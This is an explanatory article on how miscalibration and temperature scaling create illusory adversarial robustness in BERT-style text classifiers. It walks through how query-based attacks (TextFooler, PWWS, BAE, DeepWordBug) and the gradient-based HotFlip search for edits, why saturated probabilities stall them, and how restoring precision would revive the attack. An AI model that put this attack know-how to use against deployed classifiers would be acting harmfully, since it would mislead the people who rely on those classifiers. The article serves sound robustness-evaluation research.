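# How classifier calibration affects adversarial attacks on text and the robustness figures they produce

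## Confidence, calibration and how attacks on text classifiers are scored

A text classifier assigns each text a label from a fixed list, such as positive or negative for a film review, or spam or not spam for an email. An adversarial attack is a program that makes small edits to a text, such as misspelling a word or swapping it for a synonym, until the classifier's label changes, although a human reader would still give the text its original label. To measure robustness, researchers run an attack on each text in a test set and report accuracy under attack, which is the share of texts the classifier still labels correctly afterwards.

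That figure depends on the classifier's confidence (the probability it assigns to its chosen label) as well as its decisions, because most attacks use confidence to find their edits. A developer can change confidence without changing any decisions. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) did this in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*. They fine-tuned DeBERTa, a pretrained language model, on labelled film reviews to classify them as positive or negative, then divided its raw output scores by one small constant. Every prediction stayed the same, so accuracy on unedited reviews remained 89.0%, but accuracy under an attack called TextFooler rose from 17.8% to 54.4%.

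A classifier that makes all the same decisions as before therefore appears three times as robust. Explaining this increase requires defining some terms, starting with the raw scores.

### Logits, temperature and margin

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, called a logit. Logits can be positive or negative and of any size. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one. For $C$ classes with logits $l_1,\dots,l_C$, the probability of class $c$ for a text $x$ is

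$$P(c\mid x;T)=\frac{\exp(l_c/T)}{\sum_{i=1}^{C}\exp(l_i/T)}$$

where $T$ is the temperature, a positive number that divides every logit first. Ordinary use has $T=1$. Suppose a news classifier gives an article logits of 3.0 for sport, 1.0 for business and 0.5 for science. The probabilities then vary with temperature as follows.

| Temperature | Sport | Business | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.999999998 | 0.000000002 | below 0.0000000001 |
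| 0.5 | 0.976 | 0.018 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 0.821 | 0.111 | 0.067 |
| 10 | 0.385 | 0.315 | 0.300 |

Sport has the highest probability in every row, because dividing all the logits by the same positive number does not change their order. Lowering the temperature moves the probability of the top class towards 1, while raising it moves all the classes towards equal probability.

Softmax depends only on differences between logits. The difference that matters most for robustness is the margin, which is the true class's logit minus the largest logit among the other classes. If the article is about sport, its margin is 3.0 − 1.0 = 2.0. If it is about business, its margin is 1.0 − 3.0 = −2.0, and the negative sign means the classifier is wrong. An attack succeeds when its edits push a positive margin below zero. A temperature of $T$ turns a margin of 2.0 into $2.0/T$, which may be large or small but is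 still positive. With only two classes, confidence follows directly from the margin, because the true class has probability $1/(1+e^{-m/T})$, where $m$ is the margin at $T=1$.

### Calibration and its measurement

A classifier is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. In *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, Desai and Durrett (2020) give the example of 100 predictions made with probability 0.7, of which 70 should be correct. If fewer than 70 are correct, the classifier is overconfident, and if more than 70 are, it is underconfident.

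The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts $N$ predictions into bins by confidence, compares average confidence with accuracy inside each bin, and takes a weighted average of the gaps:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|b_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b_m)-\mathrm{conf}(b_m)\bigr|$$

Here $|b_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$. Suppose 100 predictions fall into two bins. The first holds 60 predictions with an average confidence of 0.95, and 51 are correct, so its accuracy is 0.85 and the gap is 0.10. The second holds 40 with an average confidence of 0.65, and 24 are correct, so its accuracy is 0.60 and the gap is 0.05. ECE is then 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. This figure is rough, because binned estimates are biased and change with the choice of bins (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026, *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*).

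Developers can also use temperature to correct miscalibration. They choose the $T$ that minimises the negative log-likelihood, which is the sum of $-\log P$ for the correct label of each text, on labelled texts that the model did not train on. A fitted temperature above 1 means that the classifier was overconfident, and one below 1 means that it was underconfident. The fitted temperature is therefore a second measure of miscalibration, and it is convenient here because it is on the same scale as the constant that Raina and colleagues used.

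### How miscalibrated BERT-style encoders usually are

BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa are encoders, fairly small pretrained models that turn a text into vectors. To make a classifier, a developer adds a classification layer and then fine-tunes the model. *How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack* (2026) surveys earlier work on single-label tasks, which mostly found these models poorly calibrated and often overconfident. Their degree of overconfidence varies a good deal with the task.

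Some of the larger calibration errors in recent measurements come from emotion recognition. Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*, fine-tuned two multilingual encoders to recognise four emotions in social-media texts. Their average ECEs were 0.129 and 0.134 on test texts from the same dataset as the training texts, and 0.226 and 0.195 on texts from a different dataset. The encoders' mean fitted temperature was 2.8. Trojan and Gebala (2026), in *HypeLoRA*, fine-tuned RoBERTa on tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of English language-understanding tests, and measured an ECE of 0.035 on film-review sentiment but 0.136 on judging whether a sentence is grammatical. Boulila, Varone and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage-Aware Calibrated Decision-Level Fusion for Mental-Health Text Classification*, fitted temperatures to twelve BERT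 and RoBERTa encoders that classify Reddit posts about mental health. All twelve were overconfident, with temperatures between 1.32 and 1.52.

Other tasks give much smaller calibration errors. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Model-Based Entity Matching* (Kamsteeg, Cardenas-Cartagena and colleagues, 2025), RoBERTa had an ECE between 0.004 and 0.055 when trained to decide whether two database records describe the same thing. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) reports values from 0.002 to 0.033 for a RoBERTa detector of machine-written text.

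A classifier with a low ECE can still give mostly extreme probabilities. In *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (2026), BERT models with six or more layers had an ECE of 0.027 to 0.033, yet at least 80% of their scores lay in the two outermost bins, next to 0 and 1. Their predictions were nearly always correct. Kamsteeg and colleagues also found scores concentrated near 0 and 1, including on datasets where the classifier made a fair number of mistakes.

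In 2020 Desai and Durrett found BERT and RoBERTa quite well calibrated on data like their training data, with an ECE between 0.018 and 0.027 and fitted temperatures between 0.99 and 1.39. On unfamiliar data, ECE ranged from 0.036 to 0.126 and the fitted temperature went as high as 3.61.

Fitted temperatures suggest that ordinary fine-tuning tends to leave logits too large by a factor of one to three. Raina and colleagues deliberately used temperatures outside that range. They used a temperature far below 1 to make one copy of their classifier almost certain of every answer, and a temperature far above 1 to make another copy split its probability almost evenly between the classes.

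### What counts as an adversarial text

An adversarial text has to do two things: change the predicted class and stay close to the original. In symbols, if $F(x)$ is the class that the classifier predicts for $x$, an edited text $\tilde{x}$ is adversarial when

$$F(\tilde{x})\neq F(x)\quad\text{and}\quad G(x,\tilde{x})\leq\epsilon$$

where $G$ measures the distance between the two texts and $\epsilon$ is the most that the evaluator allows. Image researchers can ask for changes too faint to see. Nobody can change a word invisibly, so $G$ is a stand-in for "means the same to a reader". In practice an attack may cap the number of words or characters that it changes, accept only listed synonyms, or reject an edit when a separate model scores the new sentence as too different from the old. None of these guarantees that the meaning survives, and two attacks with different limits are not really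 measuring the same thing.

*Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (Wang and Lin, 2025), a benchmark of defences for text classifiers, sets out the common measures. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unedited texts. Accuracy under attack is accuracy after the attack, and it counts texts the classifier already got wrong as errors. Attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that produce a misclassification. Of every 1,000 reviews, the original DeBERTa classifier gets 890 right before TextFooler runs and 178 afterwards, so the attack flips 712 of 890, a success rate of 80%. The rescaled copy still gets 544 right after the attack, and the success rate falls to 39%.

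Neither measure asks whether an adversarial text exists. Write $A(x)$ for the set of all texts within the permitted distance of $x$, including $x$ itself, and $c^*_j$ for the true class of the $j$-th test text. The quantity that a developer would like to know is

$$R=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\bigl[F(\tilde{x})=c^*_j\ \text{for every}\ \tilde{x}\in A(x_j)\bigr]$$

that is, the share of texts for which no permitted edit works. Nobody can check every permitted edit of a long review, so the evaluator lets an attack pick one candidate per text and checks that. Accuracy under attack is therefore always at least as high as $R$, and it exceeds $R$ by exactly the share of texts where a harmful edit was there and the search missed it.

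Rescaling the logits leaves $F$ unchanged on every possible text, so any edited review that fools one copy of the classifier fools the other, and $R$ is the same for both. TextFooler's run on the original copy shows that $R$ is at most 17.8%. The additional 36 or 37 points on the rescaled copy can therefore only be reviews for which adversarial examples exist but the search failed to find them. Such a gain is illusory robustness, meaning accuracy under attack that disappears once the search signal is restored. It is also a case of gradient masking, image researchers' term for effects that hide the search signal but leave the adversarial examples in place.

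### The attacks

Most of the evidence on text comes from four query-based attacks, which send texts to the classifier and read the probabilities it returns, but never use its gradients. Each attack tries to find the words that most affect the prediction, then edits them.

- TextFooler replaces important words with near-synonyms, which it finds by comparing word vectors, and checks that the part of speech and the overall sentence meaning stay close.
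- PWWS (probability weighted word saliency) takes its synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database, and orders its substitutions by combining a word's importance with the drop in probability that its best synonym causes.
- BAE (BERT-based adversarial examples) hides a word and uses BERT's guesses for the gap as replacements, which tend to fit the sentence but may change its meaning.
- DeepWordBug works on characters, swapping, deleting, inserting or substituting letters so that an important word turns into a typing error.

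Raina and colleagues label DeepWordBug a white-box attack, meaning one with access to the model's internals. But the title of the paper that introduced DeepWordBug calls it black-box, and its search needs only the classifier's outputs.

HotFlip is a gradient-based attack. It computes the derivative of the loss (the error measure that training minimises) with respect to the input characters, and uses it to estimate which single-character change would raise the loss most. The attacker needs the model's weights, but one backward pass through the network gives an estimate for every possible change, whereas a query-based attack would have to try them one at a time.

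### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is the best-known defence. Standard training looks for model weights $\theta$ that make the average loss $L$ small on the training texts. Adversarial training asks for weights that make the loss small on the worst permitted edit of each text:

$$\hat{\theta}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\Bigl[\max_{\tilde{x}\in A(x)}L(\tilde{x},\theta)\Bigr]$$

The inner maximization attacks the current model, and the outer minimization trains the model against what that attack found. This suits images, because pixel values can change by small amounts in any direction and gradients show which direction to choose. Words can't be adjusted this way, and running a full text attack on every example at every training step takes too much computation. Researchers have found several ways around the problem.

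The simplest form of adversarial training is augmentation, which Raina and colleagues say is also the most common. The developer trains a classifier in the standard way, attacks it once, and adds the resulting texts to the training set with their correct labels. The developer does not repeat the attack as the model changes, so this only loosely approximates the min-max objective.

Other methods move the inner step from words to embeddings, the vectors that represent words inside the network. PGD (projected gradient descent) adds a small perturbation to the embeddings and takes several steps in the direction that raises the loss, pulling the perturbation back whenever it leaves a ball of fixed radius. FreeLB takes similar steps but updates the model's weights with the average of the gradients collected along the way, so the intermediate perturbations also contribute to training. Both methods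 need much less computation than searching over words. Wang and Lin repeat the objection that a point near a word's embedding need not correspond to any word, so the model may be learning to resist perturbations that no text attack could produce.

ASCC (adversarial sparse convex combination) addresses that objection by keeping each word's vector within the convex hull of its synonyms' vectors, which is the set of all their weighted averages. A penalty favours averages that use few synonyms. The defender has to prepare the synonym lists beforehand, which Wang and Lin consider a weakness because a real attacker may use other synonyms or typing errors.

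### The 2024 study

All of these defences appear in a paper that Raina and colleagues presented at ACL, the main computational linguistics conference. It is the central study of how calibration distorts robustness figures for text. Their main experiments use the base-sized version of DeBERTa, and they use RoBERTa and BERT to check whether the pattern carries over. The main dataset is Rotten Tomatoes, a set of film reviews with two classes and about 8,500 training and 1,070 test examples. They also use a set of Twitter messages labelled with six emotions, and AG News, which covers four news topics and from which they attacked a sample of 1,000 articles. For their experiments on training temperature, they added three GLUE tasks, covering grammatical acceptability, question answering and paraphrase.

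As defences, they trained models with PGD, FreeLB and ASCC, and with data augmented by texts generated with DeepWordBug. They also adapted a newer method from computer vision, Danskin's Descent Direction, which combines several adversarial examples to choose each training update. PGD, FreeLB and ASCC shared their main settings of five adversarial steps per example and a maximum perturbation length of 1.0.

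The four query-based attacks came from the open-source library TextAttack and ran at its default settings. The figures are therefore easy to compare with other papers, many of which use the same library and defaults. The attacks are somewhat dated, though, because TextAttack includes only methods developed before 2021, as Wang and Lin noted when they used it for their own benchmark. The study covers only encoders, and Raina and colleagues left open how far larger generative models show the same effect when used as classifiers.

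## Why extreme confidence stalls attacks that only query the model

TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and DeepWordBug edit texts in different ways, but TextAttack runs all four with the same greedy search method, which changes one word at a time and uses the classifier's probabilities to decide which changes to keep. If those probabilities are so close together that rounding makes them equal, they don't show which changes are useful. On a task with two classes, a probability that moves by a billionth would guide most of these attacks just as well as one that moves by a tenth, as long as the computer could store the difference.

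### How the greedy search works

TextAttack scores each text as one minus the probability the classifier assigns to its true class, so the score rises as the classifier's confidence in that class falls.

1. Delete each word in turn, query the classifier on what is left, and sort the words by score. The word whose deletion lowers the true class's probability most comes first.
2. Take the first word and look up its 50 nearest neighbours among word vectors. Discard any neighbour that is too far away, has the wrong part of speech or changes the sentence too much, then query the classifier on each remaining substitute.
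3. Pick the substitute with the highest score. Keep it if it gives the true class a lower probability than the current text does, and otherwise leave the word alone.
4. Move to the next word in the ranking, with all the kept edits in place. Stop when the predicted class changes or the words run out.

TextAttack's version of TextFooler edits each word at most once and skips a long list of common words, including "the" and "not". DeepWordBug follows the same steps, except that it ranks words by replacing each one with a placeholder for an unknown word instead of deleting it, and it tries four kinds of typing error instead of synonyms.

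A single synonym often lowers the probability without changing the label, so the attack depends on small drops that add up over several words. It compares probabilities both to rank the words and to decide whether to keep a substitute. TextAttack sorts the words by score alone, so words with equal scores end up in an order unrelated to their influence on the classifier. The attack also rejects a substitute that only ties with the current text, because it doesn't lower the probability.

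### A worked example in 32-bit arithmetic

Suppose a two-class classifier correctly labels a positive film review with a margin of 4, and four successive synonym swaps would reduce the margin to 3, 2, 1 and finally −0.5, which flips the label. The table gives the probability of the true class after each swap, for the original classifier and for a copy with a temperature of 0.1.

| Swaps made | Margin | Probability at T = 1 | Exact probability at T = 0.1 | Probability at T = 0.1 in 32 bits |
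|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.982 | 1 − 0.0000000000000000042 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.953 | 1 − 0.000000000000094 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.881 | 1 − 0.0000000021 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.731 | 1 − 0.000045 | 0.99995 |
| 4 | −0.5 | 0.378 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |

At a temperature of 1, the first swap lowers the probability from 0.982 to 0.953, so the attack keeps it and builds on it with the second. The fourth swap flips the label. At a temperature of 0.1, the probability is exactly 1 both before and after the first swap. The score is zero both times, so the attack rejects the swap and moves on to the next word. That word's best substitute also takes the margin from 4 to about 3, and the attack rejects it too. The third swap would visibly change the probability, but only in a review that already contained the first two. The attack runs out of words and reports failure, although the same four swaps would still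 flip the label.

Probabilities this extreme are saturated, meaning that rounding hides the differences between texts. To find where saturation begins, start with how a computer stores numbers. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, so between 0.5 and 1 the neighbouring values are $2^{-24}$ apart, or about 0.00000006. Any probability less than half a step below 1 rounds to 1. With two classes, the gap between the true class's probability and 1 is very nearly $e^{-m/T}$ when the margin $m$ is large compared with $T$. The probability therefore rounds to 1 when

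$$e^{-m/T}<2^{-25}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \frac{m}{T}>25\ln 2\approx 17.3$$

The usual way of computing the softmax reaches this point slightly sooner. It adds 1 and $e^{-m/T}$ before dividing, and because floating-point numbers just above 1 are twice as far apart as those just below it, the sum rounds to 1 once $m/T$ reaches $24\ln 2\approx 16.6$. Either way, the threshold is reached when the margin divided by the temperature is about 17. TextAttack applies the softmax itself when a model returns raw logits, and it handles the resulting probabilities as 32-bit numbers.

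At a temperature of 1, only a margin above 17 would saturate the probability. At 0.1, a margin of 1.7 is enough, and at 0.01, a margin of 0.17 is enough. The same calculation works for other number formats and for a web service that rounds probabilities to a few decimal places.

| What the attack receives | Margin divided by T at which the probability becomes 1 | Exact confidence at that point |
|---|---|---|
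| 64-bit number | 37.4 | above 0.9999999999999999 |
| 32-bit number | 17.3 | 0.99999997 |
| Four decimal places | 9.9 | 0.99995 |
| 16-bit number (float16) | 8.3 | 0.9998 |
| 16-bit number (bfloat16) | 6.2 | 0.998 |
| Two decimal places | 5.3 | 0.995 |

Ordinary classifiers can be confident enough to reach the lower rows of the table. If an attacker sees only the rounded probabilities, a developer who serves a model in bfloat16, a common memory-saving format, could stall the attack on many easy texts without any rescaling.

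In the 32-bit example, the classifier's output still contains the lost information. The first swap raises the wrong class's probability about 22,000-fold, from about $4.2\times10^{-18}$ to $9.4\times10^{-14}$. A 32-bit number can hold both values because floating-point numbers are spaced much more finely near zero than near 1. An attack that tried to raise the wrong class's probability would keep the swap, but TextAttack's score uses only the true class's probability, which has rounded to 1.

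Some search methods don't require an improvement at step 3. TextAttack's beam search, which can follow several partly edited texts at once, takes the highest-scoring candidate whether or not it beats the current text, so it would keep editing a saturated review. But when all the candidates tie, the scores can't guide the choice, so the edits would be arbitrary until they happened to lower the margin enough for the scores to differ.

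### With two classes and exact arithmetic, temperature has no effect

Raina and colleagues don't attribute the failure to rounding. For TextFooler on a two-class task, however, a short argument leaves little else that could cause it. The probability of the true class is $1/(1+e^{-m/T})$, which rises strictly with the margin at any positive temperature. For any two texts $a$ and $b$,

$$P_T(a)<P_T(b)\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad m(a)<m(b)$$

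and the temperature has dropped out of the right-hand side. TextFooler only ever asks which of two probabilities is lower. It does so when it ranks the deletions, when it picks the best substitute and when it compares that substitute with the current text. Its test for success, whether the predicted class has changed, depends only on the sign of the margin.

If the attack is run on two copies of a classifier that differ only in temperature, both runs start from the same text, so they produce the same ranking and make the same first edit. They therefore reach the second word with the same text, and likewise every later word. In exact arithmetic, the two runs would end with identical texts, and accuracy under attack would be the same at a temperature of 0.001 as at 1. The same argument applies to BAE and, apart from the letters it picks at random, to DeepWordBug.

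Raina and colleagues found that the temperature made a difference of 37 percentage points for TextFooler. The search must therefore depend on more than the order of the probabilities. Rounding would explain this, because it turns small differences into ties. Their correction fits this explanation, since when they attacked a copy with a less extreme temperature, the results for TextFooler and BAE matched those for the original classifier to two decimal places.

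Moderate overconfidence therefore shouldn't protect a two-class model from these attacks when they receive full 32-bit probabilities. Even if fine-tuning left the logits three times too large, the top of the usual range, a review that should have a margin of 5 (99.3% confidence) would have a margin of 15, which is still below the 32-bit threshold.

### Two cases where temperature matters anyway

PWWS is an exception because it uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order. To rank a word, TextAttack replaces it with the unknown-word placeholder and records the score, known in PWWS as the word's saliency. It then applies a softmax across all the words' saliencies and multiplies each result by the score of that word's best synonym. Both factors change with temperature, so the order of their products can change too.

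For instance, suppose that replacing word A with the placeholder lowers the margin to 0.5, and that replacing it with its best synonym lowers the margin to 2.0. For word B, the two margins are 3.0 and 1.7. At a temperature of 1, A's product is about 7% larger than B's, so PWWS edits A first. At a temperature of 0.5, B's product is about 38% larger, so the order reverses even without rounding. But PWWS uses this product only to rank words, and then accepts or rejects synonyms in the same way as TextFooler. Temperature alone might therefore make PWWS somewhat less efficient, but it could still accumulate edits.

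The other exception is any task with three or more classes, where the true class's probability depends on all of its rivals:

$$P_T(c\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{j\neq c}e^{(l_j-l_c)/T}}$$

At a low temperature, the rival class with the largest logit dominates the sum over rivals, so lowering the true class's probability is almost the same as lowering its margin over that rival. At a high temperature, every rival counts about equally, and the attack lowers the true class's logit relative to the average of the others.

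The difference can lead an attack to the wrong edit. Take the sport article from the earlier example, with logits of 3.0 for sport, 1.0 for business and 0.5 for science. One swap raises business to 2.0 and leaves science unchanged, for a margin of 1.0. Another raises business and science to 1.4 each, for a margin of 1.6. The first swap is closer to flipping the label. At a temperature of 1, the attack chooses it because it lowers the probability of sport to 0.690, compared with 0.712 for the second. At a temperature of 10, the attack chooses the second swap because it lowers the probability to 0.370, compared with 0.373 for the first.

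Underconfidence can thus mislead an attack on a multi-class task even in exact arithmetic. Overconfidence tends to help the attack, because it focuses the search on the class closest to overtaking the predicted one. If an overconfident multi-class model resists attack better than the original, rounding is still the likely reason.

### Underconfidence and the values just above one half

With two classes and a very high temperature, the true class's probability is close to $\tfrac12+\tfrac{m}{4T}$. Every review therefore gets a probability near one half, and the margin affects only the last few digits stored. Raina and colleagues report that their underconfident DeBERTa classifier has a mean confidence of 50.00007% on unedited film reviews, which is 0.0000007 above one half. Since 32-bit numbers in this range are about 0.00000006 apart, only about a dozen distinguishable values lie between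 an average review's probability and one half. On reviews that PWWS had edited, mean confidence was 50.00004%, which leaves about seven.

The paper doesn't report the temperature $T$, but the mean confidence implies that a typical margin divided by $T$ was about 0.0000028. For a review with a margin of 4, $T$ would be around 1.4 million.

A dozen values is coarse, but it still lets the attack detect large gains. If a margin of 4 covers twelve steps, each step is worth about a third of a logit. The swap in the earlier example, which lowers the margin from 4 to 3, moves the probability by about three steps, so the attack keeps it. A swap that lowers the margin by 0.1 usually disappears in the rounding. In the overconfident copy, even large gains disappear until the margin is nearly zero.

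A higher temperature would do more damage, but at a temperature of around 34 million, a margin of 4 would round to a probability of exactly one half. Both classes would then have the same stored probability, so the probabilities would no longer show which class the model had chosen. An overconfident model has no such limit, because its predicted class remains clear when the probabilities saturate.

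### What happened to the rescaled classifiers

Raina and colleagues ran all four attacks on the original DeBERTa classifier and on its overconfident and underconfident copies. PWWS's edits to film reviews lowered the original's mean confidence from 97.08% to 86.04%, but lowered the overconfident copy's only from 99.98% to 99.95%.

The table shows accuracy under attack in per cent. Accuracy on unedited texts was 89.0% for Rotten Tomatoes, 93.8% for AG News and 93.1% for the Twitter emotion messages.

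| Dataset | Attack | Original | Overconfident copy | Underconfident copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes (2 classes) | TextFooler | 17.8 | 54.4 | 21.0 |
| | PWWS | 20.4 | 59.3 | 25.2 |
| | DeepWordBug | 20.1 | 65.6 | 32.2 |
| | BAE | 31.4 | 37.7 | 31.2 |
| AG News (4 classes) | TextFooler | 31.6 | 84.8 | 59.2 |
| | PWWS | 42.3 | 88.2 | 70.8 |
| | DeepWordBug | 46.2 | 88.2 | 75.7 |
| | BAE | 78.5 | 85.7 | 81.1 |
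| Twitter emotions (6 classes) | TextFooler | 5.8 | 16.6 | 6.8 |
| | PWWS | 11.8 | 28.9 | 15.2 |
| | DeepWordBug | 8.3 | 31.0 | 14.7 |
| | BAE | 30.2 | 30.6 | 29.6 |

The film-review result also holds for RoBERTa and BERT. Under TextFooler, overconfidence raised RoBERTa's robustness figure from 17.0% to 53.6% and BERT's from 21.0% to 45.8%. Underconfidence raised RoBERTa's to 20.4% and did not change BERT's.

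The mean confidence of 99.98% probably comes from a mixture of many saturated reviews and a few close to the boundary between the classes. If every review had exactly that confidence, the margin divided by temperature would be about 8.5, well short of 17, and TextFooler would have worked as usual. The mean would also be 99.98% if one review in a thousand had a confidence of 0.8 and the rest had 1.

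Even the overconfident copy lost about 35 percentage points to TextFooler, because the attack can still succeed in two ways. Some reviews have a margin small enough for the probabilities to stay below 1. In others, a single substitute changes the label, and the probability of the original label drops from 1 to nearly 0. On a saturated review, the strict search amounts to trying every permitted one-word edit of the original text. The classifier's probabilities there are about as informative as its labels, so TextFooler has little more information than a label-only attack, which receives just the predicted class, and its search isn't designed for that situation.

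This would explain why BAE lost so little effectiveness. It was the weakest attack on the original film-review classifier and the strongest on the overconfident copy. BAE's substitutes need not keep the meaning, so it can replace "good" with "bad" and flip the label in one step. TextFooler's near-synonyms have smaller effects, so it more often has to combine several. Counting the words changed in each successful attack would test this explanation directly, but Raina and colleagues didn't do this.

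The same reasoning may account for part of the contrast between AG News and the Twitter messages. On AG News, TextFooler's success rate dropped from 66% to 10% when the model became overconfident. A news article usually contains many words that point to its topic, and an attack has to change several before the label flips. A short message about someone's feelings may depend on a single word such as "angry". The datasets also differ in the number of classes, and Raina and colleagues don't state the temperatures, so the effect sizes aren't strictly comparable across datasets.

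Underconfidence has less consistent effects. It raised the robustness figure for TextFooler by 3 percentage points on film reviews and 28 on AG News. Coarser rounding can't explain the larger increase on AG News unless the temperature was also higher there, because 32-bit numbers near one quarter, where the four-class probabilities lie, are twice as closely spaced as those just above one half. The attack's pull towards the average rival could have contributed, as could the smaller effect of each word in a longer text. TextFooler's figure rose by only 1 point on the six-class Twitter task, which suggests that having more classes isn't enough to produce a large increase.

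### Scrambled word rankings and the "noisy signal" explanation

Raina and colleagues offer a more general explanation. They argue that a badly miscalibrated model's confidence varies very little from one text to another, so an attack gets a "very noisy signal" of what each edit does. The search then converges very slowly or fails.

They tested this by comparing how an attack ranked the words in each film review for the original classifier and for the overconfident copy. They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation averaged 0.28 for PWWS and 0.29 for TextFooler, with standard deviations across reviews of 0.24 and 0.26.

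Overconfidence clearly scrambles the rankings, mostly because rounding leaves words tied and the sorting routine puts tied words in an arbitrary order. A narrow range of probabilities can't scramble TextFooler's rankings by itself. With two classes and exact arithmetic, TextFooler's correlation would be 1 however narrow the range, because squeezing the probabilities together keeps them in order. (PWWS's correlation could fall somewhat below 1 even without rounding.) There is also no obvious source of random noise, since a fine-tuned encoder normally gives the same text the same logits each time.

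Rounding may also explain why the correlation is above zero and varies so much between reviews. If a review has a small margin, few of its words tie and the two rankings nearly agree. If the margin is larger, deleting one or two decisive words may still bring the probability visibly below 1. Those words then rank at the top of both rankings, and the others are left in arbitrary order. If no deletion visibly changes the probability, the whole ranking is arbitrary.

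Most of the damage, however, probably comes from rejecting useful swaps rather than from ranking words badly. An attack that rejects the useful swaps never gets beyond its first edit. A bad ranking makes the attack waste queries and change words unnecessarily, but TextAttack's recipe for TextFooler sets no limit on queries, and the search visits every word it may edit unless it succeeds first. If each swap lowered the margin by a fixed amount regardless of the others, the order would not affect the final margin. The rank correlations therefore measure the less harmful failure, and Raina and colleagues report no corresponding measurement for the accept-or-reject step.

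Both explanations start from the fact that confidence barely changes between texts, but they imply different fixes. If the narrow range were itself the problem, storing the same probabilities more precisely wouldn't help. If rounding is the problem, an evaluator could restore much of the attack by switching to 64-bit numbers, even with the temperature left at 0.1. In the worked example, the first swap would then lower the stored probability from 1 to slightly below 1, and TextFooler would keep the swap. Scoring texts by the wrong class's probability should help for the same reason, even in 32 bits. Raina and colleagues report neither test, though on a two-class dataset either would be an easy way to determine which explanation is right.

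## Why extreme confidence stalls attacks that use gradients

High confidence also shrinks the gradients available to an attacker who has the classifier's weights. Many attacks use only the gradient's direction, so they keep working until its entries are too small for the computer to store. Attacks that also penalise awkward or unfaithful edits become less effective sooner, because the penalty can outweigh a small gradient.

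### The gradient for two classes

Gradient-based attacks usually try to raise the cross-entropy loss, which is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the true class. With two classes, $p=1/(1+e^{-m/T})$, and so

$$L=\log\bigl(1+e^{-m/T}\bigr),\qquad \nabla_x L=-\frac{1-p}{T}\,\nabla_x m$$

$\nabla_x m$ points in the direction in embedding space that raises the margin fastest. The minus sign reverses it, so following the gradient lowers the margin, as the attacker wants. The temperature appears only in the positive factor $(1-p)/T$, so in exact arithmetic an overconfident copy's gradient can differ from the original's in length but not in direction.

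The table gives the size of this factor as an attack pushes a review's margin from 4 down to 0.

| Margin | T = 10 | T = 1 | T = 0.1 | T = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.040 | 0.018 | $4.2\times10^{-17}$ | $1.9\times10^{-172}$ |
| 2 | 0.045 | 0.119 | $2.1\times10^{-8}$ | $1.4\times10^{-85}$ |
| 1 | 0.048 | 0.269 | 0.00045 | $3.7\times10^{-42}$ |
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.500 | 5.0 | 50 |

The smallest positive 32-bit number is about $1.4\times10^{-45}$, so the first two entries in the last column become zero.

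It might seem that the gradient should vanish much earlier, as soon as $p$ rounds to 1 and $1-p$ becomes 0, which happens when $m/T$ reaches about 17. That can happen in a classifier with a single output. But BERT-style classifiers usually have one logit per class, and the software works out each logit's contribution separately:

$$\nabla_x L=\frac{1}{T}\bigl[-(1-p)\,\nabla_x l_{\text{true}}+q\,\nabla_x l_{\text{wrong}}\bigr]$$

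where $q$ is the wrong class's probability. On paper, $q$ equals $1-p$, but in the computer it survives long after $1-p$ has become zero.

In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) report both nonzero and zero gradients in image classifiers trained to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot paper. They worked through the last layer's arithmetic by hand for two similar images. The first had logits of 18.5 and −18.1, a margin of 36.6, which gave the wrong class a probability of about $1.3\times10^{-16}$ and left the gradient nonzero. The second had logits of 49.2 and −48.6, a margin of 97.8, and both the wrong class's computed probability and the gradient were zero.

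A two-logit classifier therefore loses half of its gradient first and the rest much later.

| Number format | m/T at which the true class's half vanishes | m/T at which the whole gradient vanishes |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 37 | 708 to 745 |
| 32-bit | 17 | 87 to 104 |
| bfloat16 | 6 | 87 to 93 |
| float16 | 8 | 10 to 17 |

The lower end of each range applies when the hardware treats the smallest numbers in a format as zero. Between the two thresholds, the gradient reflects only the wrong class's logit. It may still be a good guide, because the two logits were almost equal and opposite in both ballot examples, which suggests that edits raising one tend to lower the other.

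As the temperature falls, TextFooler and similar attacks should therefore fail before gradient-based attacks do. On a review with a margin of 4, TextFooler already stalls at a temperature of 0.1, but the gradient doesn't vanish until the temperature falls below about 0.046.

Underconfidence does even less damage. At a very high temperature, $p$ is close to one half and the factor is about $1/(2T)$. The underconfident DeBERTa copy has a temperature roughly estimated at 1.4 million, which gives a factor of about $3.6\times10^{-7}$. A 32-bit floating-point number can easily represent a value that small.

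### HotFlip's ranking of character changes

If $v_a$ and $v_b$ are the vectors for the old and new characters, HotFlip's estimate of the rise in loss is

$$(v_b-v_a)\cdot\nabla_x L=-\frac{1-p}{T}\,(v_b-v_a)\cdot\nabla_x m$$

The factor is the same for every flip in a given text, so it can't change their order. Suppose three flips would lower a margin of 4 by an estimated 1.2, 0.8 and 0.1. At a temperature of 1, their scores are 0.022, 0.014 and 0.0018. At 0.1, they are about $5.1\times10^{-17}$, $3.4\times10^{-17}$ and $4.2\times10^{-18}$, still in the same order. At 0.01, all three round to zero in 32-bit floating point, and the attack can't use the scores to choose between them.

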